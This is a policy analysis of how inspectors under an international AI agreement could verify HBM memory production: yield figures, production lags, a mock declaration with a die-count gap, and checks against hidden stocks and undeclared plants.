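Companies rarely publish their yields, and it is often unclear which step a reported figure measures. In May 2024, an SK hynix executive told the Financial Times that the yield of the company's HBM3E chips was close to the target of 80 percent (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"*). For HBM4, the company reportedly reached 70 percent in trials before mass production (Tsai and Wang, *SK Hynix reportedly hits 70% yield in HBM4 testing*). By July 2026, HBM4 was in mass production, and SK hynix described its yields on an earnings call only as "stable" (Song and Choi, 2026, *HBM4 Yield and Quality Stable… HBM4E Mass Production in 2027*).

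Samsung's figures are more useful because some of them separate the dies from the stacks. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) puts the front-end yield of Samsung's 1c DRAM at only around 50 percent in 2025. That yield had passed 80 percent by early 2026, according to 권's July article, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (2026). The article also reports that some in the industry put the yield of finished HBM4 at about 70 percent. In August, TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) relayed a figure of 80 percent for Samsung's HBM4 and an estimate by industry insiders that SK hynix's was also in the 80s.

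The August figure for Samsung could mean three things. The table shows each of them for a wafer with 550 HBM4 dies.

| What "80 percent" might measure | Other yield assumed | Stacks per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks that pass, out of those begun | 80% die yield | 29 |
| Core dies that pass the wafer test | 99% per bond | 32 |
| All core dies, from wafer to working stack | None | 37 |

The last reading is unlikely because, if Samsung's die yield was only a little above 80 percent, almost every bond would have had to succeed. The second is also doubtful, since 권 gives the die yield separately. The first fits the reports best and implies a yield of 98.2 percent per bond, so the 99 percent in the worked example may be too high.

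If an established maker's die yield and bonding yield are both now between 75 and 85 percent, an HBM4 wafer gives 26 to 33 stacks, compared with 22 to 35 across the low and high cases. For 100,000 wafers a month, published yields therefore cut the uncertainty from about 1.3 million stacks to about 700,000, which is still enough for 90,000 accelerators. The narrower range wouldn't apply to CXMT, whose reported yield is far lower, and Micron's yields may differ from those of its Korean rivals.

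The word "yield" can also mean something else. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Chen, 2026) reported a "reliability yield" from Samsung's internal tests of a product it had yet to commercialise. That may be the share of samples that survived stress tests, which can't be used in the conversion formula. A treaty form should ask for the number of objects that entered and passed each test, and the checker should calculate the percentages.

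It would also be a mistake to apply the yield per bond from one stack height to another. *YAP+* (2025), a yield model for hybrid bonding, criticises earlier models for treating bonding yield as constant. Patel and colleagues similarly note that in HBM, a slight tilt that is harmless after a few layers can become unacceptable higher up. The industry estimates quoted earlier for taller stacks are consistent with this. A constant yield of 98.2 percent per bond would lower the stack's yield by only about 6 percentage points from 8-high to 12-high, compared with 10 to 20 in those estimates. It would also give a 16-high stack a bonding yield of 74 percent, compared with 40 to 60 percent in the estimates.

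### The delay between wafers and stacks

The conversion must also match stacks to the month in which the fab started their wafers. TweakTown reported a production time of more than six months, so November's stacks come from wafers started in May or earlier.

Suppose a company raises its HBM wafer starts by 5,000 a month, from 50,000 in January to 100,000 in November, roughly the growth reported for Micron in 2026. If each wafer yields 33 stacks six months after it is started, the company's November output is 2.3 million stacks, made from the 70,000 wafers it started in May. A checker who compared that output with November's 100,000 wafer starts would expect 3.3 million stacks and accuse the company of hiding a million.

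The error reverses when production falls. If the company later cut its wafer starts from 100,000 to 70,000 a month, it would still finish 3.3 million stacks a month for the next half year. Dividing those stacks by the new wafer starts would give 47 stacks per wafer, more than even the high case allows, and a checker might start searching for a secret fab.

A company could also exploit the delay by overstating it. While its starts are growing by 5,000 wafers a month, each extra month of delay it claims lowers its expected output by about 165,000 stacks, enough for 20,000 accelerators. The checker can test the claim against the stock in process. If the delay is six months, the 525,000 wafers started from June to November are still in the chain at the end of November. If it is seven months, May's 70,000 should be there too, for a total of 595,000. An inventory audit could distinguish the two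 cases, provided it covered the wafers and dies at the stacking plant as well as those in the fab.

The delay may change over time. In the 2024 interview, the SK hynix executive said that the company had halved the time it needed to mass-produce HBM3E. He might have meant the time each wafer spends in production or the time it took to reach full volume, and only the first would affect this calculation. Yields can change too, so for a wafer started in May, the checker should use the die yield from the month the fab tested it and the bonding yield from the month the plant stacked its dies. Samsung's HBM4 yield reportedly rose so quickly in 2026 that using a figure from even a few months earlier or later would distort the result.

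### What 80,000 extra wafers could produce

The formula can also estimate how much HBM a country could add by converting other DRAM capacity. In the middle case, a company that moved 80,000 wafers a month into HBM, the reverse of the switch Samsung reportedly considered in 2025, could make 2.6 million HBM3 stacks a month, enough for 330,000 accelerators. This assumes it had the TSV tools and bonders to handle the wafers. With HBM4, whose dies are 115 square millimetres, it could make 2.3 million stacks a month, enough for 280,000 accelerators. The first stacks would appear about six months after the switch.

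This estimate depends heavily on the condition about tools. About 73,000 of the 80,000 wafers would need vias, and the rest would be for top dies. With top-die wafers added, Samsung's apparently idle TSV capacity of 30,000 wafers a month would support about 33,000 of the 80,000, or 930,000 HBM4 stacks. The stacking plants would need spare capacity too. To finish 2.3 million stacks, they would have to start nearly 2.6 million, place about 31 million core dies a month and obtain 2.6 million good base dies. A checker who only multiplied 80,000 by 28 would be estimating what the DRAM fab could support, and the country might be able to make less than half of that.

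### A declaration that doesn't add up

The mock declaration below uses invented figures for a company that makes only 12-high HBM3. The company has started 100,000 wafers a month for the past year, so the delay doesn't affect the comparison. The wafers averaged 448 good dies each at wafer test.

| November return | Opening stock | Receipts | Shipments | Scrap | Closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
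| DRAM fab: wafers | 500,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Thinning line: wafers | 40,000 | 99,000 | 98,500 | 500 | 40,000 |
| Dicing: good core dies | 4,000,000 | 44,128,000 | 44,000,000 | 128,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Bonding and final test: stacks | 300,000 | 3,300,000 | 2,925,000 | 375,000 | 300,000 |

Every row balances. The thinning line received as many wafers as the fab shipped, and 98,500 wafers with 448 good dies each do come to 44,128,000 good dies. The plant finished nearly 30 stacks for each wafer it diced, well within the range between the low and high cases. Its bonding yield was 88.6 percent, which matches a yield of 99 percent per bond. A checker who looked only at wafers, stacks and yields would approve the return.

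The mismatch is between dies and stacks. The plant needed 39,600,000 core dies to begin 3,300,000 stacks of twelve layers, but 44,000,000 went to bonding. The other 4,400,000, a tenth of the total, would be enough to begin 366,667 more stacks, of which 325,000 would pass at the declared yield. Those stacks, from a single month's production, would supply about 40,000 accelerators.

There may be an innocent explanation, so the checker should begin with questions:

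- Did every stack have twelve layers? If 1.1 million of them had sixteen, the dies would all be accounted for. Those stacks would hold 32 gigabytes instead of 24, and the buyers would know.
- Did the bonding machines reject any dies after picking them up? The plant should have entered those as scrap, and it may still have them.
- When does the plant count a stack as begun? If it waits until the top die is in place, a growing number of part-built stacks could hold dies that appear on no line of the return.
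- Did any loose dies leave the building, for example to a contractor, a research laboratory or another stacking plant? If so, the checker needs the recipient's return.
- How many base dies did the plant receive and how many does it have left? An extra 366,667 stacks would have needed as many base dies.
- Was there a similar gap in October and September? A steady 10 percent could come from the way the plant counts. If the gap first appeared in November, the checker should ask what changed that month.

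## Checking the declaration and finding what it leaves out

The company could answer each of these questions with more figures of its own, so the checker also needs evidence from outside the company. A false declaration may not contain a mismatch. Suppose a company omitted the same 10,000 wafers a month from its figures for the fab, the TSV line and the stacking plant, and also omitted the 330,000 stacks it made from them. Every row would still balance, and the company would have enough undeclared memory for about 41,000 accelerators a month.

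### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have written a good deal about checking AI agreements, but they have focused mostly on processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which six would track chip production and three would send inspectors into fabs. HBM comes up mainly as one of the parts that only a few companies make. Article VI of the draft treaty names HBM fabrication but leaves the monitoring methods to the unwritten annex.

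The proposed methods need some adapting for memory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on the chips it can make. In a memory fab, this would limit total DRAM output. The fab could go from making no HBM to making mostly HBM without adding a lithography machine, so inspectors would also need to count the machines that etch vias.

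*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorised chip designs. This is easier to apply to DRAM, because inspectors could compare the masks in use with the mask sets the DRAM fab declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors confirm a plant's claimed capacity with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, and estimates that this could be ready in less than a year. Its entries on fabs are about chips in general.

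The table lists the main checks, from the least to the most intrusive.

| Check | Declared figure it tests | Where it works best | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Total sales and stock | Finished stacks | An exact count, or which plant made them |
| Customs data | Shipments between countries | Wafers and stacks that cross a border | Movements inside one country |
| Satellite images | The site list and each site's status | DRAM fabs | What a building makes |
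| Supplier and customer records | Tools bought, materials used, stacks received | Stacking plants | Output that uses old stock or unlisted suppliers |
| Tool inventories | Nameplate capacity | TSV lines | How much the tools are used |
| Cameras and exit monitoring | Wafers in and out | DRAM fabs and TSV lines | What is in a closed box, or how many dies work |
| Inspectors inside | Product mix, stocks and scrap | Stacking plants | Goods moved before the visit, or sites nobody listed |

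### Checks from outside the plant

Financial accounts are the least intrusive source because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron already publish them for investors. If a company reports its HBM revenue separately, an analyst can divide it by an average price to estimate how much memory it sold. The research group Epoch AI used a version of this method to estimate smuggling. For two Samsung distributors alleged to have sold restricted HBM to China, it treated revenue above the normal level as HBM sales and assumed a price of $15 a gigabyte.

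At that price, an extra $100 million would mean about 420,000 16-gigabyte stacks, or 625,000 at $10 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative, and prices also vary by customer and generation. Accounts could probably expose a declaration that left out half a company's output, but not one that left out a tenth.

Customs records can confirm Micron's wafer shipments from Japan to Taiwan, but not Samsung's, which never leave South Korea. The standard international customs category for memory chips covers both HBM and DDR5, so inspectors would also need the invoices. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that exceed the known needs of the declared sites in a region. For HBM, a delivery of base dies or bonding machines to a region with no declared stacking plant would be a good reason to ask questions. Import records would show no such deliveries if a country made the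 dies and machines itself.

Satellite images are most useful for checking the site list. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a fab is too large and complex. This is probably true of a modern DRAM fab too, though not of a stacking plant.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also proposes using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down. That should work if the whole fab stops, but a fab that only switches from HBM to DDR5 will still use a lot of power and look the same from above.

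Suppliers' records give more detail. In June 2026, South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor disclosed in a regulatory filing that SK hynix had ordered 44.2 billion won worth of its bonding machines for delivery by early September (Kang (2026), in *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4*). Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, estimated the order at about 15 machines, at roughly 3 billion won each.

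The number of machines in the 2026 order depends on their price. TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) reported that SK hynix had agreed to buy 12 machines from another supplier for 42 billion won, or 3.5 billion each. At that price, it would cover only 12 or 13. The filing also doesn't identify the building where SK hynix would install the machines, or show whether they would replace older ones. An inspector would need Hanmi's delivery notes to find out.

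Purchases of materials are another useful check, because a plant that bonds with film should use more of it as it bonds more layers. If film purchases doubled while declared output stayed flat, the plant might be stockpiling film, wasting more of it, or making undeclared stacks.

### What tool service can show

The companies that maintain the tools may know more than the companies that sold the materials. Bonding machines need precise alignment and close control of heat, so their makers send engineers to maintain them. A service record would presumably give the machine's serial number, its building, the date of the visit and the parts replaced. It might also give the running hours, which an inspector needs to tell a busy stacking plant from an idle one.

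A dispute in spring 2025 showed how much a memory maker can depend on this service. According to *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025), Hanmi had been SK hynix's only supplier of thermal-compression bonders since 2017. Hanmi had a service team of more than 40 people just for SK hynix (Asia Economy, *Hanmi Semiconductor Establishes Dedicated A/S Team for SK Hynix*). In March 2025, SK hynix ordered 12 bonders from Hanwha Semitech, a rival that Hanmi accused of infringing its patents.

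Hanmi then reportedly raised its prices to SK hynix by 25 to 28 percent, started charging for maintenance that had been free, and withdrew its engineers from the HBM line at Icheon. DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers* reported that Hanmi withdrew all its service engineers from SK hynix's factories, not just those on the HBM line. The engineers returned after SK hynix placed a $30.7 million order, according to Tsai and Wang in *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order*.

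Hanmi, a company outside SK hynix, had engineers on the HBM line who knew the machines. An inspector could use Hanmi's records to confirm how many bonders the plant had and where they were. If those engineers regularly visited a building that wasn't on the site list, the inspector would have a strong reason to visit it too.

The dispute also shows how service records could mislead. Hanmi's visits to the line stopped during the withdrawal, but Wang's account mentions no halt in production. An inspector could have concluded from the missing visits that SK hynix had stopped making HBM. Machines can presumably run for some time without the supplier's engineers, and a memory maker may have trained its own.

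The records are also spreading across more suppliers. TrendForce reported that SK hynix had been ordering equipment from a third supplier, ASMPT, since 2024. It was also considering alternatives to everything it bought from Hanmi, which supplied more than ten types of equipment. An inspector who asked only Hanmi would miss some of the bonders. The declaration should name the company that services each tool, and the treaty should require that company to answer inspectors' questions.

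### Checks inside the plant

For a tool inventory, inspectors compare the serial numbers of the tools on the plant's floor with the suppliers' delivery lists. This is most useful at the TSV lines, where a few groups of tools limit HBM output. Idle tools are a problem because a company could start them the day after the inspectors leave.

Nuclear inspectors put numbered seals on equipment and containers, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened or used them. Scher and colleagues cite International Atomic Energy Agency figures of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place around the world. A seal on a stored via etcher would show whether anyone had used it since the last visit, without an inspector having to stay in the building.

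Cameras can count the wafers moving through a plant. Fabs commonly ship wafers in boxes of 25, so the 99,000 wafers that left the fab in the mock declaration would fill nearly 4,000 boxes, or about 130 a day. A camera at the loading dock could easily count those boxes, and another beside the via etchers could count the wafers going into them. Neither camera could distinguish HBM wafers from server-memory wafers in a closed box.

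Scher and colleagues offer the 1987 INF Treaty as a precedent for monitoring exits. The treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and for thirteen years it allowed inspections of certain plants that had made them. Inspectors at the gates could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. This worked because missiles are big. Inspectors at a stacking plant would have to check bags and parcels as well as lorries, because finished stacks are tiny. Exit monitoring makes much more sense at a DRAM fab.

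Inspectors inside the plant can check figures that nobody can check from outside. Wasil and colleagues describe how chemical weapons inspectors begin with a tour, agree a plan, inspect the site and then review its records. At a DRAM fab, an HBM inspector could take wafers partway through production and measure their dies. At a stacking plant, the inspector could count loose core dies and ask to see the scrap. Interviewing staff would also help, since a technician who loads the bonders knows roughly how many hours they run.

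A visit still covers only what is in the building that day. If the company had notice, it could have moved stock elsewhere, and it may already have destroyed last month's scrap. The draft treaty allows short-notice inspections, which make this harder.

### Stocks from before the first return

The largest omission could be legal if the form asks only for production. The United States announced its controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply fully. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. It puts Samsung's total direct sales to China at 11.4 million stacks, and the total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million.

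AI Frontiers gives the same total with a slightly different breakdown. It reports that Huawei and Baidu, a Chinese internet company, stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks in the nine months when controls seemed likely, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the last month. That would make the last month's purchases about ten times the earlier monthly average. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million stacks to Samsung, while Patel and colleagues attribute 1.6 million to other suppliers or indirect routes. Those 1.6 million would be enough for 200,000 accelerators.

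Samsung could hardly have made 7 million stacks in a month. Epoch AI describes the stockpile as mostly 8-high stacks of 16 gigabytes. At the 52 stacks per wafer worked out earlier for that size, 7 million stacks would take about 135,000 wafers, not far below the 170,000 a month that ETNews gave for Samsung's whole HBM capacity a year later. Many of the stacks presumably came from Samsung's own stock, so sellers as well as buyers need to declare an opening inventory.

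A declaration that began in January 2025 and covered only production would have missed all 13 million stacks. By comparison, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. An inspector who looked only at Chinese production would have badly underestimated how many accelerators China could build.

Epoch AI's estimate shows how an opening inventory helps. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei then made about 300,000 accelerators with 64 gigabytes of memory, which need four stacks each, and 610,000 with 128 gigabytes, which need eight. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, that used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would supply 280,000 more of the 128-gigabyte accelerators, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026.

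If an agreement took effect in 2027, little of this stockpile might therefore be left. But the estimate depends on the 80 percent share, and it leaves 2.6 million stacks with other companies. According to TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, has suggested that Huawei may have bought stacks through shell companies. The opening inventory should therefore cover everyone who holds HBM, including distributors, packaging plants and warehouses, and record who owns the stacks and which building they are in.

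The date of the inventory matters as much as its coverage. If governments announce an agreement months before the count, companies will have the same reason to stockpile as they did in 2024. It would be better to set the inventory date before the negotiations became public and require companies to account for every stack they have bought or sold since.

An undeclared stock should eventually show up in the number of accelerators. If a country declares 2 million new stacks and no opening stock or imports, but makes 500,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, at least 2 million stacks came from an undeclared source. However, this mismatch appears only when someone uses the stock, which may be after the country has left the agreement.

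### Omissions along the chain

Dies and thinned wafers can also disappear between sites, where neither the sender nor the receiver counts them. A cumulative gap between one site's shipments and the next site's receipts is normal if goods are in transit at the end of the month, but it should stay about the same size. If a DRAM fab shipped 99,000 wafers a month to a thinning line that received only 94,000, 30,000 wafers would be missing after six months, enough for almost a million HBM3 stacks.

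The remedy is to make someone responsible for the goods at every moment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes this for advanced AI chips through a chain of custody, a record of who holds each chip. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible. For HBM, the record should start with boxes of wafers and include transport companies and warehouses. The site list should include any building that stores wafers or dies. Numbered seals would let an inspector check stored wafers without opening the boxes.

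A fab might also cheat by reporting HBM wafers as ordinary DRAM, which would keep its total of wafer starts correct. The company would then have to account for DDR5 chips that don't exist. A wafer of SK hynix's 16-gigabit DDR5 has room for about 1,250 dies, compared with 640 for the HBM3 die. If the fab relabelled 10,000 HBM wafers, it would appear to have made about 11 million working DDR5 chips that no one had tested or bought.

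Inspectors can find such wafers earlier by measuring dies on samples from the DDR5 lots, or by comparing the number of wafers that entered the via etchers with the number declared for HBM and server memory. Of the two checks, only measuring will catch wafers for top dies.

At the stacking plant, the easiest place to hide good stacks is the scrap. The plant in the mock declaration scrapped 375,000 stacks in November. If 5 percent of those were working stacks falsely labelled as failures, the plant would have about 19,000 undeclared stacks, enough for 2,300 accelerators. Its yield would look only slightly worse than usual.

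Retesting a random sample would probably expose this. The chance that a sample contains at least one good stack is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of scrap that works) raised to the power of the sample size

If 5 percent of the scrap works, a sample of 59 stacks gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one good one. If only 1 percent works, the inspector needs 299 stacks for the same chance. Both samples are tiny compared with 375,000, but the inspector, not the company, has to choose the stacks. The plant's own test machines could test the sample if the inspector first ran some stacks known to be good and some known to be faulty.

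The plant would have to keep its scrap so that the inspector could sample it. The draft treaty already counts broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. Extending this rule to failed HBM stacks would remove most of the benefit of mislabelling working stacks as failed. The plant would need some storage space, but not much, because the stacks are so small.

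The hardest omission to find is a whole stacking plant. Suppose the fab in the mock declaration secretly supplied an undeclared plant that made 100,000 12-high HBM3 stacks a month. On the earlier assumptions, that plant would need about 3,000 wafers and 113,000 good base dies a month. If the fab recorded those wafers as scrap, its scrap would rise from 1,000 wafers a month to 4,000. Recording them as DDR5 or as stock would leave the signs already described.

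The base dies would be just as hard to explain. The plant would also need bonders, carriers and test machines, and people to run and repair them. Inspectors should therefore ask suppliers for every delivery address, not only those of declared plants. They should also ask about packaging contractors, particularly in China, where outside firms are building capacity to stack CXMT's wafers.

Employees may be the best source. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for people who report violations. They also suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, because a determined government might stop employees from contacting inspectors. Inspectors also need the right to visit suspicious addresses at short notice.

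Stacks recovered from assembled packages would also look like supply from an undeclared plant, so the form should have a separate line for them.

### What companies want to keep secret

These checks need the information that memory makers guard most closely. Yields are sensitive because they reveal costs. A company with a die yield of 60 percent spends a third more on wafers for each good die than one with a yield of 80 percent. Product mix reveals who is winning orders. If Samsung's declaration listed stacks with Nvidia's custom base die, SK hynix could see how much of Nvidia's business it was losing.

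Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. South Korea restricts the transfer abroad of what it calls national core technologies, which include DRAM technology. Counts of wafers and stacks reveal little about how to make them, but test results and process records might reveal more. An inspectorate would probably need an agreement with the South Korean government before foreign inspectors could take such records out of the country.

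During a severe chip shortage in September 2021, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers to voluntarily answer 26 questions about their stocks, orders, sales and customers. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, wanted to know where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them, and she warned that she might use legal powers to compel answers (BNN Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*).

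Samsung and SK hynix both replied by the November deadline but left out important details. Kim's *US May Increase Pressure for Additional Semiconductor Data* reports that Samsung withheld customer data and inventory levels, and marked everything it sent as confidential. SK hynix gave its inventory by industry, such as computers, rather than by product. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) reported that the US government had agreed to let companies that refused to name customers group their sales in a similar way.

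The South Korean government said it had coordinated the level and content of the submissions with the United States, according to the trade publication eeNews Analog.

An HBM declaration with the same gaps would be almost useless to a checker, who would need Samsung's inventory figures to complete the balance equation and the customers' identities to match the stacks sent with the stacks received. SK hynix's "computers" category could have combined HBM with the DDR5 in servers.

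The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 2021 request was voluntary, came from one foreign government and was mainly about other kinds of chips. A treaty could require answers from every member, but it would also have to override some private contracts, since Samsung said its contracts barred it from disclosing customer information.

### Ways to protect the figures

The US Commerce Department protected companies partly by publishing only combined results. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) drew on more than 150 responses. It reported, for example, that buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021, which doesn't reveal any single buyer's stock.

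With only three HBM makers, publishing the median would reveal the middle company's figure. A total for South Korea would let SK hynix subtract its own output and learn Samsung's. Combined figures hide each company's output only if they cover all three makers, and even then each company could work out the total for the other two.

Publishing ranges would hide more. If a company were listed at 90,000 to 110,000 HBM wafers a month, the public would know roughly how large it is. But inspectors would still need the exact number, because at 33 stacks per wafer that range spans 660,000 stacks a month, enough for more than 80,000 accelerators.

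Delaying publication protects most figures better. HBM suppliers agree prices with customers once a year, so a figure published after the next round of talks is much less useful to those customers. Old yields are also a poor guide to current costs when a company can raise its yield by 20 percentage points in six months, as Samsung reportedly did. But wafer counts are valuable because they give early warning, so the inspectorate would have to receive the figures immediately.

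That leaves giving access only to the inspectorate, which is probably necessary but may not satisfy the companies. In 2021, Samsung and SK hynix withheld their most sensitive data from the US government, even though they could mark data so that only the government would see it. They would have more reason to worry under a treaty led by the United States and China, because inspectors might come from countries with competing memory makers.

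Keeping the detailed records at the plant would reduce the risk. Inspectors would read them there, choose their own samples and take away only the results of the checks, such as the size of any discrepancy between the die and stack counts. They wouldn't need to see recipes or machine settings. Other governments would have to trust the inspectors' arithmetic, so each team should include people from more than one country. The plant should also keep the records under seal in case another team needs to repeat the work.
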